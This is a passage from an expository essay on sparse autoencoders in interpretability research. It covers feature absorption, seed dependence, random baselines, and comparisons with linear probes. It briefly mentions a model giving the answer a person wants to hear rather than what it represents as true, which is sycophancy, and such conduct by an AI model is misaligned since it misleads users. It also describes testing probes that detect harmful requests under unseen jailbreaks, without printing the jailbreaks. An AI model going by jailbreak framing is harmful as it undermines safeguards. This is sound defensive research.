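A problem can move from one group to the other. In 2024 reconstruction error looked like an ordinary puzzle, since each new design reduced it. By late 2025 Google DeepMind was citing error that "shows no signs of going away" as a reason to think complete reverse engineering was still far off. Two or three years of persistent error make it harder to assume that the puzzle has a solution, but they don't prove that it has none. Newton's followers waited sixty years for a solution to the problem of the moon's perigee.

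The problems of testing explanations matter most for the question of shared standards. Sharkey and colleagues recommend testing methods on networks whose mechanisms are already known, and building benchmarks that everyone can use. Mature sciences also argue about validation, but Sharkey and colleagues were still asking how anyone could tell a correct explanation of a network from a merely plausible one. Kuhn thought a paradigm would normally supply much of the answer.

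By 2024, sparse autoencoders were established enough to teach to other disciplines, though specialists had not yet agreed on how well they worked. CCN's *Keynote & Tutorial* (2024) describes a session for neuroscientists in which Jack Lindsey of Anthropic and four university researchers introduced superposition and sparse autoencoders as a way to deal with it. Its abstract mentions rapid conceptual and technical advances. Nanda's *Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a talk at a machine learning workshop that December, reviewed how well the method had worked over the past year and what its biggest problems were.

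### What shared training can establish

Shared tools and skills are weak evidence of a paradigm, because rival schools can use the same ones. The Abbé Nollet made the Leyden jar famous with public demonstrations but never accepted Franklin's explanation of it. Similarly, two researchers who learned activation patching at ARENA may disagree about whether a network has a definite set of features.

DeepMind's change of direction is a modern example. Its team concluded that the "skills, tools and tastes" of interpretability researchers transfer well to problems outside traditional reverse engineering. The skills include designing controlled experiments, working with a model's activations and looking for alternative explanations of a result. If the team is right, the training remains useful when researchers change their aims, so we can't infer much about which aims people share from their having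 had it.

These research tastes are a partial exception. Kuhn counted shared values as part of a paradigm, and ARENA deliberately teaches some, such as suspicion of a convincing result that nobody has tried to disprove. But most experimental sciences share that value, and it doesn't specify what a network's parts are.

Changes to a syllabus are better evidence, if we look at which parts changed. ARENA has kept induction heads and the indirect-object circuit as central examples while rearranging the material on superposition and dictionaries around them. If interpretability had never had anything in common to teach, we would expect courses to replace their central examples every few years. ARENA's changes fit a community that shares exemplars in Kuhn's narrow sense but is less sure of its theory and its main method.

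Other courses have kept the theory more prominent. *Unit 6* of BlueDot Impact's 2023 course on AI safety included the mathematical framework for transformers and the toy model of superposition in its readings. Slides from Stanford (2026) still introduced language models' representations through the linear representation hypothesis and superposition. Students in 2026 were still learning to think of a model's activations as sums of feature directions, whether or not their course recommended sparse autoencoders for finding them, though university teaching often lags behind research and a lecturer can present a hypothesis without endorsing it.

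## Evidence that dictionary latents are not a network's basic units

Students who learn to treat a model's activations as sums of feature directions will expect a good dictionary to list those directions. Researchers can test this expectation indirectly, without knowing the true features. If a network has a definite set of features and sparse autoencoders find them, three things should follow:

1. Dictionaries of different sizes should agree. A larger one should keep the smaller one's latents and add features the smaller one had no room for.
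2. Dictionaries should also agree if they differ only in their random seed, which sets the weights that training starts from.
3. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a dictionary trained on it should contain nothing comparable.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, state the hope behind these predictions more precisely. They call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units do not divide into smaller ones). Experiments published between 2024 and 2026 went against all three predictions, though to different degrees.

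### What counts as a feature

The predictions can only be as definite as the meaning of "feature", and researchers have never agreed on one. Olah and colleagues meant a property of the input that the network represents as a direction. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for an idealized, human-understandable concept that the model represents. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) defines features mathematically, as the directions whose sparse sums make up the activations. Many papers call the latents themselves features.

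If features are human concepts, there is little reason to expect dictionaries to match, because people can divide the same subject coarsely or finely. One latent for words that begin with L is as reasonable as separate latents for capital and lowercase L. If features are the directions that a network's later layers actually use, the network determines them, and two dictionaries that differ can't both be right. If a feature is whatever a dictionary contains, no dictionary can be wrong. Someone who switches between these meanings can explain away any mismatch between dictionaries. The predictions are meaningful only if the network determines the set of features, and a complete list of features for safety purposes would require the same.

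### Splitting and absorption

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues noticed that dictionaries of different sizes did not quite match. In one dictionary, a single latent responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as text. A larger dictionary had three latents instead, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. This is called *feature splitting*, and by itself it is a minor problem, because the narrower latents are easy to recognize and together cover the same cases.

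*Feature absorption* is a more serious problem: a latent fails to fire on some of the tokens it should detect, and a more specific latent fires instead. Chanin and colleagues studied a latent in a dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 2B that seemed to detect tokens starting with S. It did not fire on "short", although the model can spell the word and a linear probe classified it correctly. A latent for variants of "short" fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular), about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Deleting this latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After the team removed the probe's direction from the latent, deleting it no longer had a significant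 effect.

This arrangement lowers the sparsity penalty. Let g be the direction for "starts with S" and s the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The word "short" always has both features, so its activation is g + s. Two latents, one along g and one along s, rebuild it with a strength of 1 each, for a penalty of 2. If the second latent instead points along (g + s)/√2, which also has length 1, it rebuilds the activation alone with a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41.

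| Token | Separate latents | Penalty | With absorption | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sand" | g at 1 | 1 | g at 1 | 1 |
| "short" | g at 1, s at 1 | 2 | merged latent at 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both versions reconstruct both activations perfectly, so training favors the one with the lower penalty. The general latent must not activate on "short", and the encoder can ensure this by taking the dot product with g − s, which gives 1 for "sand" and 1 − 1 = 0 for "short". Chanin and colleagues' proof doesn't fix the length of the merged direction, so in their proof the penalty falls all the way to 1.

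They confirmed the effect with four made-up features at right angles in 50 dimensions and a dictionary of four latents. The autoencoder recovered all four features when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature could occur only together with another. The features were linear, sparse and not in superposition, and the dictionary had exactly the right size, so the fault lay in the training objective. Human concepts often form such hierarchies. For example, every pig is a mammal and every mammal is an animal.

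Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main latents don't activate at all and one other latent clearly replaces them. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for autoencoders, extends the measure to partial absorption and to absorption by several latents at once. The texts that activate a latent most strongly don't show where it should have activated but didn't. A latent whose top examples all involve deception could therefore still miss some kinds of deception entirely.

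### Dictionaries of different sizes

To compare dictionary sizes, Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. They then inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, a procedure they call *stitching*. If the reconstruction improves, the new latent adds information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the new latent duplicates information already there, so the team replaces the smaller dictionary's related latents with it instead of keeping both.

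Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smallest. One responded to the phrase "make sure". The theory allows for this, since 768 latents can't represent many thousands of features separately. However, some latents in larger dictionaries resembled *several* latents in a smaller one, as if training had combined them. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each color and shape, uses two to represent a blue square, for a penalty of 2. A dictionary with nine, one for each combination, uses only one, for a penalty of 1.41. This is the same reduction as in absorption, but here neither feature implies the other. Extra latents therefore give an autoencoder room to store combinations, and doing so lowers the penalty.

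Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the directions of a dictionary's 49,152 latents rather than on activations. It had 2,304 latents and used about four to rebuild each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, German, electricity, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of about the same size.

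If this is right, no size gives a canonical set, because small dictionaries leave features out and large ones merge them. But the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. A model that knows facts about Einstein might also use a direction for him, even though that direction overlaps with the one for scientists. The experiment shows that people can break down many latents, but not that the model does. Leask and colleagues were unsure whether canonical units exist.

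### Different random seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested the second prediction. They trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order but different random seeds. They then paired latents across the two dictionaries to make the pairs as similar as possible, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

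Two dictionaries from separate training runs shared only 42% of their latents. Among nine dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in each appeared in none of the others. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Unshared latents were harder to interpret on average, but many had good explanations, so a researcher who trains one dictionary will miss latents that another run would have found.

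Latents overlapped more between seeds in older ReLU autoencoders with the L1 penalty than in TopK ones, even at the same sparsity. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 had found more than 90% of latents shared. TopK was one of the successful fixes for shrinkage and scored better on the usual metrics, but those metrics do not measure whether a second run would find the same latents.

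Later work makes the disagreement look less arbitrary. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents on GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared across runs, comparing only decoder directions. The average was about 75%, but most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable latents, those that rarely reappeared, fired less than half as often as the stable ones and mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. Deleting them did little damage to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions, even when the team deleted four times as many unstable latents as stable ones.

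The directions of the unstable latents concentrated in a part of the activation space that was similar from run to run. Two runs could learn different latents that describe the same region, just as any two arrows at right angles can describe every position on a flat map. A feature that occupies several dimensions, such as the circle of weekdays, might produce this ambiguity. However, the region had an effective size of 59–65% of the available dimensions, so the agreement between runs is fairly weak.

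Some of the disagreement between seeds also comes from stopping training when the reconstruction error levels off. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2026) trained autoencoders on a network that does addition modulo 113, the task whose circuit Nanda and colleagues had worked out. The error stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, but agreement between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 passes. Even after the long runs, the average similarity between each direction and its nearest match was 0.73, where 1 would mean they were identical.

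### Random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested the third prediction on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained dictionaries on each normal model and on versions with random weights. As a control, they fed a normal model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation. A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents per dictionary, then used that explanation to judge which of the marked tokens in a text activated the latent.

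In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Among the smallest models, the trained networks scored higher than the random ones, consistent with Bricken and colleagues' random-weights comparison on a one-layer transformer.

A random network might look interpretable because text is already sparse, in that any given word or topic is absent from most sentences. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of the text's properties and the columns of D are their directions. A random weight matrix W turns this into Wx = (WD)z, which keeps the same sparse list z but gives its properties new directions. An autoencoder could recover z from this output even though the layer has computed nothing of interest. Heap and colleagues showed with toy data that this explanation is plausible, but left open whether it accounts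 for their results.

The latents did differ in kind. In random networks, they usually fired on one token or a few. In trained networks, latents in later layers fired on a wider variety of tokens, which suggests that they respond to something more abstract. The team first released the paper as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the later title limits the claim to the metrics. The third prediction therefore fails for the usual interpretability score, but it may hold for a score that measures abstractness.

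### Known features and random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues tested four autoencoder designs on synthetic data with known features. They generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with 20 active at a time on average, and gave each autoencoder the correct dictionary size and sparsity. In the more realistic version, some features were active in about 6% of examples and others in only about three per million. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

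When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, a close relative that applies the limit across a batch of tokens instead of to each one, found 3 out of 3,200. BatchTopK still explained about 67% of the variance, so a dictionary can reconstruct its inputs fairly well while finding almost none of the features. The test may be unrealistically hard in one respect, because it had one active feature for every five dimensions, whereas a typical dictionary in the same paper's language-model experiments had one active latent for every fourteen. It may be too easy in another, because its features were independent, whereas real ones form hierarchies that make absorption possible.

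Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real models, where they compared trained dictionaries with three partly random ones:

- In a *frozen decoder*, the dictionary's directions keep their random starting values, and training adjusts only the encoder.
- In a *soft-frozen decoder*, the directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.
- In a *frozen encoder*, the weights that determine which inputs activate each latent stay random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the directions.

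The results are for BatchTopK dictionaries on the middle of Gemma 2 2B, with 160 latents active on average. Probing measures how well the best one or five latents identify a concept, such as a person's profession. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others.

| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
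|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing, five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Interpretability scores were close too, at 0.90 for the trained dictionary and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that standard tests can't confirm that a dictionary has learned meaningful features.

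One weakness of the comparison is that the paper's summary sets the fully trained dictionary against whichever baseline did best on each test, though no single baseline matches it on all of them. Across all the models and layers, the fully trained dictionary was also significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

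The baselines are also only partly random. A similarity limit of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37°. Random directions in a space as large as Gemma's start out nearly perpendicular to any given feature, but a turn of that size can raise their similarity with it to about 0.6, far more than chance would produce. A frozen decoder has random directions, but its encoder can still learn when each latent should fire, which is what both probing and labeling depend on. The frozen encoder is therefore the fairest control for those tests, and only about 30% of its latents had interpretability scores above 0.7.

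Flaws in the tests may partly explain these results. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited *SAEBench* and found two of its measures too unreliable to use. The others were noisier and worse at telling dictionaries apart than researchers had assumed. A near tie on such a test is weak evidence that two dictionaries are equally good, and equally weak evidence that the trained one found real features. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

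### Structure in the error

*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found a great deal of order in the error that dictionaries leave. A linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its size. If a dictionary had found most of a network's features, we might expect the remaining error to be noise or a scattering of rare features. Larger dictionaries also mostly had trouble with the same passages as smaller ones, which we would not expect if each increase in size simply filled in more of the missing features.

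The paper suggests that the unpredictable half may be a different kind of error, some of it introduced by the autoencoder. The predictable half could reflect dense structure, meaning components that are active on most inputs. A method that looks for rare features is badly suited to finding these components. Gao and colleagues had raised a similar possibility when they found that some error seemed to remain at any dictionary size.

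### Repairs and replies

Shrinkage had a clear cause and a repair that worked, and a few of the later problems can also be at least partly repaired. Longer training removes some of the disagreement between seeds. Researchers can also run every interpretability test on a random network or a partly random dictionary as a baseline, and report only the difference. Splitting hardly needs a repair unless researchers expect there to be one correct level of detail.

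Seed dependence and absorption have partial remedies. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many runs, removed duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. But this training made some latents less reproducible, which suggests that less stable directions also help with reconstruction.

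One proposal for reducing absorption is the nested or *Matryoshka* autoencoder. It rebuilds the activation several times, first with a small group of latents and then with progressively larger groups that include it. If the small group contains "starts with S" but not "short", firing the general latent on "short" improves that group's reconstruction. This targets the cause of absorption, but it did not solve the wider problem of finding features. In the test with 3,200 known features, Matryoshka was one of the three designs that recovered only 7–9%. It found slightly more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most common ones.

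Another reply is that a useful description doesn't have to be unique. Paulo and Belrose recommend thinking of a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition", and Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and keep the one that suits the task. This is reasonable, but it gives up the original reason for wanting a complete list of features. If another seed would have produced a different list, the absence of a deception latent from this list is little evidence that the model can't deceive.

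The merged latents and the structured error challenge the theory most directly, but they bear differently on two beliefs: that networks represent features as directions, and that the sparsest description of the activations will reveal those features. Absorption refutes the second belief even in a toy model where the first is true by construction. Merged latents and disagreement between seeds could have the same cause, so they don't refute the first belief either. The error's predictability is more direct evidence against the first belief, because it suggests that activations contain something other than a sparse sum of directions. Doubts about latents also weaken the argument for superposition that relied on the millions of latents found in Claude 3 Sonnet.

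## Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods on practical tasks

A sparse autoencoder could be useful even if its latents are not a network's basic units. From late 2024, several teams tested this by comparing sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on practical tasks, such as detecting harmful requests or removing dangerous knowledge from a model.

This was a new standard for the field. Most earlier papers had compared dictionaries with one another on reconstruction error and sparsity. Those scores can rank dictionaries, but they can't show whether a dictionary is needed, because linear probes and well-written prompts reconstruct nothing and so have no score to compare. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) listed three earlier case studies in which sparse autoencoders had helped with a practical task. They knew of only two studies in which the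 method had failed to help.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a similar test in March 2025. They wanted a task that someone could describe without mentioning interpretability. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were ever going to help with ambitious goals, such as understanding what deception looks like inside a model, they should already make something new possible. Kuhn expected such standards to come from the paradigm itself, but this one came from outside, since counting missed harmful requests doesn't require believing in superposition.

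The old scores, such as reconstruction accuracy, were also a poor guide to which dictionaries were better. *SAEBench* tested more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs on eight measures. The nested Matryoshka design reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK and BatchTopK, but it did best on five of the eight measures. Chanin later weakened this result, because the two measures that failed his audit were among those five. At some settings, scores on both fell as training went on, as if an untrained dictionary were better than a trained one.

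*SAEBench* also reported that other methods beat sparse autoencoders on several of its tasks. In causal editing, which aims to change one fact without changing others, a method trained on labeled examples scored 0.87 and a standard dictionary from the Gemma Scope collection scored 0.71 in Chanin's audit. The most reliable measure he tested was a set of 113 probing tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues.

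### Probing under difficult conditions

Each of the 113 tasks is a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, whether a headline ran on the front page, or whether one sentence follows logically from another. Kantamneni and colleagues ran the texts through Gemma 2 9B and saved the activation at the last token in one layer. For the SAE probe, they encoded this activation with a published dictionary, picked the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two answers, and trained a logistic regression on them. The main alternative was an ordinary linear probe, which is logistic regression on the activation itself, and they also tried four other standard classifiers.

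They expected the ordinary probe to win when data were plentiful, because encoding an activation can only lose information. Their hope for sparse autoencoders lay in harder conditions. An ordinary probe is *dense*, meaning that it can use every dimension of the activation, so with poor data it may fit accidental patterns. A probe restricted to a few meaningful latents might avoid this. The team tried four conditions:

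- *Scarce data:* between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- *Class imbalance:* between 5% and 95% of the examples had the answer "yes".
- *Label noise:* up to half of the training labels were flipped at random.
- *Distribution shift:* on eight tasks, the test examples differed in kind from the training examples. Some were translations, and others replaced historical figures with cartoon characters.

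Training many SAE probes and reporting whichever did best on the test data could easily have produced apparent wins. To avoid this, the team imagined a practitioner who chooses one of several methods for each task using separate validation data. They then asked whether adding SAE probes to the options raised the final test score. The score was the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. A perfect classifier scores 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

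With plentiful, balanced data, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks. The average test score fell slightly, which can happen when a method looks best on validation data by luck. SAE probes did not improve the average score at any level of data scarcity or class imbalance, although the practitioner picked them for up to 40 tasks. Validation data would be misleading under label noise and distribution shift, so the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression in those settings. The SAE probe was no better with noisy labels and often worse under distribution shift.

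A latent labeled "mentions of living rooms" failed under distribution shift. It detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC dropped to 0.64 when the team translated the sentences into French, because it did not fire on the French phrase at all. The latent had learned something closer to an English expression than the concept its label described.

Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset, using each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text instead of its activation at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues used the same method, the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. When they also let the ordinary probe combine tokens, by learning which ones to attend to, the share fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels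 described this as a pattern in which early results favored sparse autoencoders, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers worked equally hard on the alternative. Newer dictionary designs did not help significantly, despite their better reconstruction.

### Harmful intent and new jailbreaks

Smith and colleagues tested in depth how well probes detect one concept, whether a user is asking for something harmful. They made this harder with *jailbreaks*, wordings designed to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. They trained the probes on prompts with four jailbreaks, then tested them on two new ones, along with harmful and harmless requests from different sources. The prompts also included innocent tasks that involved harmful text, such as counting its words.

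A dense linear probe on Gemma 2 9B was almost perfect, with an AUC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompts and 0.999 on new ones. Probes that used a single SAE latent did much worse and could not fit the training data. With about 20 latents, SAE probes fitted the training data and did nearly perfectly on familiar prompts, but they were clearly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The team also trained the SAEs further on chat conversations, in case the originals had missed features specific to chat, but this closed only about half of the gap.

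In another experiment, the team trained a linear probe on the dictionary's reconstruction instead of the original activation. Its AUC was about 0.001 lower on the training data but 0.048 lower on new kinds of prompts. The dictionary had therefore discarded information that hardly mattered for familiar prompts but helped the probe generalize.

The comparison was slightly unfair to sparse autoencoders. While inspecting latents, the team noticed that one of the best at separating the two groups of prompts seemed to detect question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so they removed this and similar clues before the final test. If they hadn't inspected the latents, the dense probe might have learned to look for question marks. Smith and colleagues thought they could have found the problem by other means, given more time.

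Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, objected that such tests don't measure how well a dictionary divides up a model's activations. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might lose, because there was never a strong reason to think that a classifier limited to a few concepts would generalize better. One reader of the *Takeaways* post added that a concept such as logical entailment might combine many features, or that the model might not represent it at the layer the researchers chose. In both cases, the reader argued, only a dense probe can combine many weak clues.

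This is a good objection to treating a probe's score as a measure of whether latents are true features. It is weaker against the reconstruction experiment, because a perfect dictionary would have lost nothing there. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the study, also replied that people need to detect harmful intent, so a large gap counts against the method whatever causes it. He said the probing study was only one of several reasons he changed his mind.

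### Steering and concept detection

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared how well different methods detect concepts and steer a model toward them. For each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models, it took 500 concepts from the published labels of dictionary latents, so each concept supposedly had its own latent. GPT-4o mini wrote some texts that expressed each concept and some that didn't, and the methods that needed labeled data learned from 144 examples per concept.

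In the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions while each method pushed it to include the concept. A language model then gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a low rating reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the score 0.

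| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the paper's own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen using labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not tested |

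*Difference in means* produces a simple steering vector by averaging the activations for texts with the concept and subtracting the average for texts without it. It beat the latents at both detection and steering, although its lead in steering was modest. It won 59% of the steering comparisons on individual concepts, whereas prompting won 94%. The linear probe was excellent at detection but worse than the latents at steering, so a method that detects a concept well doesn't necessarily steer well.

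A classifier that only counted words, without access to the model's activations, did about as well at detection as the best-chosen latent. The generated texts must therefore have given the concept away through their vocabulary, so small differences near the top of the column mean little. The latents' low score of 0.695 came largely from their labels, because choosing a latent with labeled examples raised it to 0.917. Wu and colleagues accepted that poor labels partly explained the poor performance of sparse autoencoders. However, choosing latents with labeled examples did not improve steering.

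Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used a different method to select latents. They labeled latents using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They looked for latents that fired often on posts with a given tag and seldom on others, kept at most the 50 best matches from each set of posts, and found a suitable steering strength for each. On several sets, these latents steered about as well as LoRA did in *AxBench*, though not as well as prompting.

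The comparison with LoRA favors the latents, because Jørgensen and Hansen selected promising ones while *AxBench* used a sample of published labels. Their tags were probably easier targets too, since prompting also scored higher on them. But when they considered only whether the concept appeared in the answer, their selected latents came close to prompting, while a random sample of latents with published labels did not. Some latents evidently steer well, but the published labels are a bad way to find them. Jørgensen and Hansen still described steering with latents as controlled damage to the model and thought it more useful for research than for products.

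If understandable latents make a dictionary good for steering, dictionaries with higher interpretability scores should steer better. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* with 90 dictionaries of five designs, trained on three models. The rank correlation between interpretability and steering performance was 0.30, which means that the more interpretable dictionary also steered better in roughly 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest dictionaries but slightly negative among those with many active latents.

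The team then selected latents by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence in its next token. This improved steering by about 53% over the best earlier selection method, and the correlation between steering performance and interpretability fell to around zero. Heap and colleagues found that automated interpretability scores can be as high for random networks as for trained ones, so the correlation may be weak partly because the scores are a poor measure of interpretability. Someone who wants to steer a model should test what a latent does instead of trusting a clear label.

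### Unlearning and personal information

*Unlearning* means removing particular knowledge from a model while leaving the rest intact. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to make two small Gemma models unlearn knowledge that could help someone build biological weapons. Intervening on a single biology-related latent could make a model fail some of the test questions, with little effect on other subjects. But intervening on many latents to cover more topics had side effects at least as large as those of an existing method based on fine-tuning.

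Setting the latents to zero did not work, possibly because each latent held only part of the knowledge, and the team had to force them to negative values. *SAEBench* points out that zeroing removes a concept completely only if researchers have found every latent that represents it. Its version of the test finds latents that fire on biology papers but rarely on Wikipedia articles, makes them negative whenever they fire, and checks the model's answers about dangerous biology and other subjects. Gemma 2 2B had enough knowledge to make the test meaningful for only one of the existing question sets, so there is less evidence on unlearning than on probing.

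The clearest practical success came from a commercial system. Goodfire, an interpretability company, worked with the Japanese technology company Rakuten to detect personal information in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. The classifiers were trained on synthetic messages but had to work on real ones in English and Japanese. SAE probes generalized to the real messages much better than other probes did. Goodfire also reported that SAE probes had an advantage on non-English and noisy data.

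Moving from synthetic to real messages is a distribution shift, the setting where Kantamneni and colleagues had found SAE probes weakest. The two results are compatible because a method that loses on average can still win on a particular task. Goodfire had a commercial interest in the outcome, but Rakuten also had to detect real personal information. The system was 15 to 500 times cheaper than having a language model judge each message, with similar accuracy. Most of that saving comes from using probes instead of a language model, so it doesn't favor sparse autoencoders over other probes.

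### Known and unknown concepts

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the mixed record. In the tests that sparse autoencoders lost, researchers specified the concept in advance, such as happy tweets, the Golden Gate Bridge or dangerous biology. When people know what they want, they can collect examples of it or ask for it in a prompt. Sparse autoencoders instead produce a long list of concepts that nobody had to specify, and researchers can pick the ones that answer a question.

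Their main example is a study of what makes people click on news headlines. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the latents that predicted clicks, and had a language model describe each one. The descriptions became hypotheses, for instance that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, common phrases or direct prompting of a language model, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

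Another example comes from Anthropic's work on attribution graphs, in which Claude wrote a couplet that rhymed "grab it" with "rabbit". A latent for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line, which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme, and interventions confirmed this. To find this with a probe, a researcher would have had to guess in advance that "rabbit" was worth looking for.

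Unreliable latents are also less of a problem for discovery than for detection. A latent for surprise that misses half of the surprising headlines fails as a detector, but it can still lead researchers to a hypothesis about surprise, which they can then test without the dictionary by labeling the headlines directly.

The argument is only convincing if simpler methods can't make the same discoveries, and in several cases they could:

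- Kantamneni and colleagues studied a dataset of human and AI-written text in which one of the best latents fired mainly on punctuation. This led them to notice that the AI texts more often ended with a period and the human texts with a space. They later ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it too was most active on punctuation.
- In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a latent seemed to disagree with many of the labels. Three language models, voting together, judged 25% of the labels wrong. Logistic regression could also flag the suspicious sentences.
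- Marks and colleagues had used latents to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it guessed people's professions from their biographies. Deleting gendered words from the text turned out to work well too.
- In an exercise on auditing a model, searching its training data by meaning proved to be a good alternative to sparse autoencoders.

Marks concluded that such cases shift some of the credit from sparse autoencoders to other interpretability methods if the simpler method also uses the model's internals, as a linear probe does, and that they weaken the case for interpretability itself if the simpler method is a text search.

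The first two cases weaken Peng and colleagues' argument less than they appear to. Kantamneni and colleagues used latents to find both problems and only then showed that a probe could have revealed them, which is easier when one knows the answer. A probe also gives a single direction, so it may fail to reveal a false clue that is only the second or third most important. On the mislabeled sentences, the grammar latent was considerably more accurate than a probe trained on the faulty labels. Ordinary methods were good enough for these discoveries, but sparse autoencoders made them faster, at least for researchers who could use a dictionary someone else had already trained.

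The headline study is stronger evidence because it compared several methods directly, although the researcher who led it also co-wrote the position paper. But it examined what headlines have in common, so it supports sparse autoencoders as a tool for analyzing data more than as a way to understand how a model works. One member of the DeepMind team thought it was still unclear whether sparse autoencoders generate better hypotheses about models than methods that don't examine a model's internals.

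The distinction between known and unknown concepts also doesn't cover every case. Personal information is a known concept, yet SAE probes detected it well. Peng and colleagues accept that there are exceptions and don't rule out more. Marks pointed to other cases, where people know what worries them but can't collect clean examples of it. For instance, a model might give the answer it represents as true or the answer it predicts a person wants to hear, and the two may be identical in all the available data. In the work on professions, what impressed him was that researchers could remove the influence of gender without any labels for gender. The probing studies and *AxBench* gave the simpler methods labeled examples, so they don't show what would happen without labels. A member of the DeepMind team doubted that people would often lack clean examples in practice if they put as much effort into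 collecting data as into interpretability.

### How far the results reach

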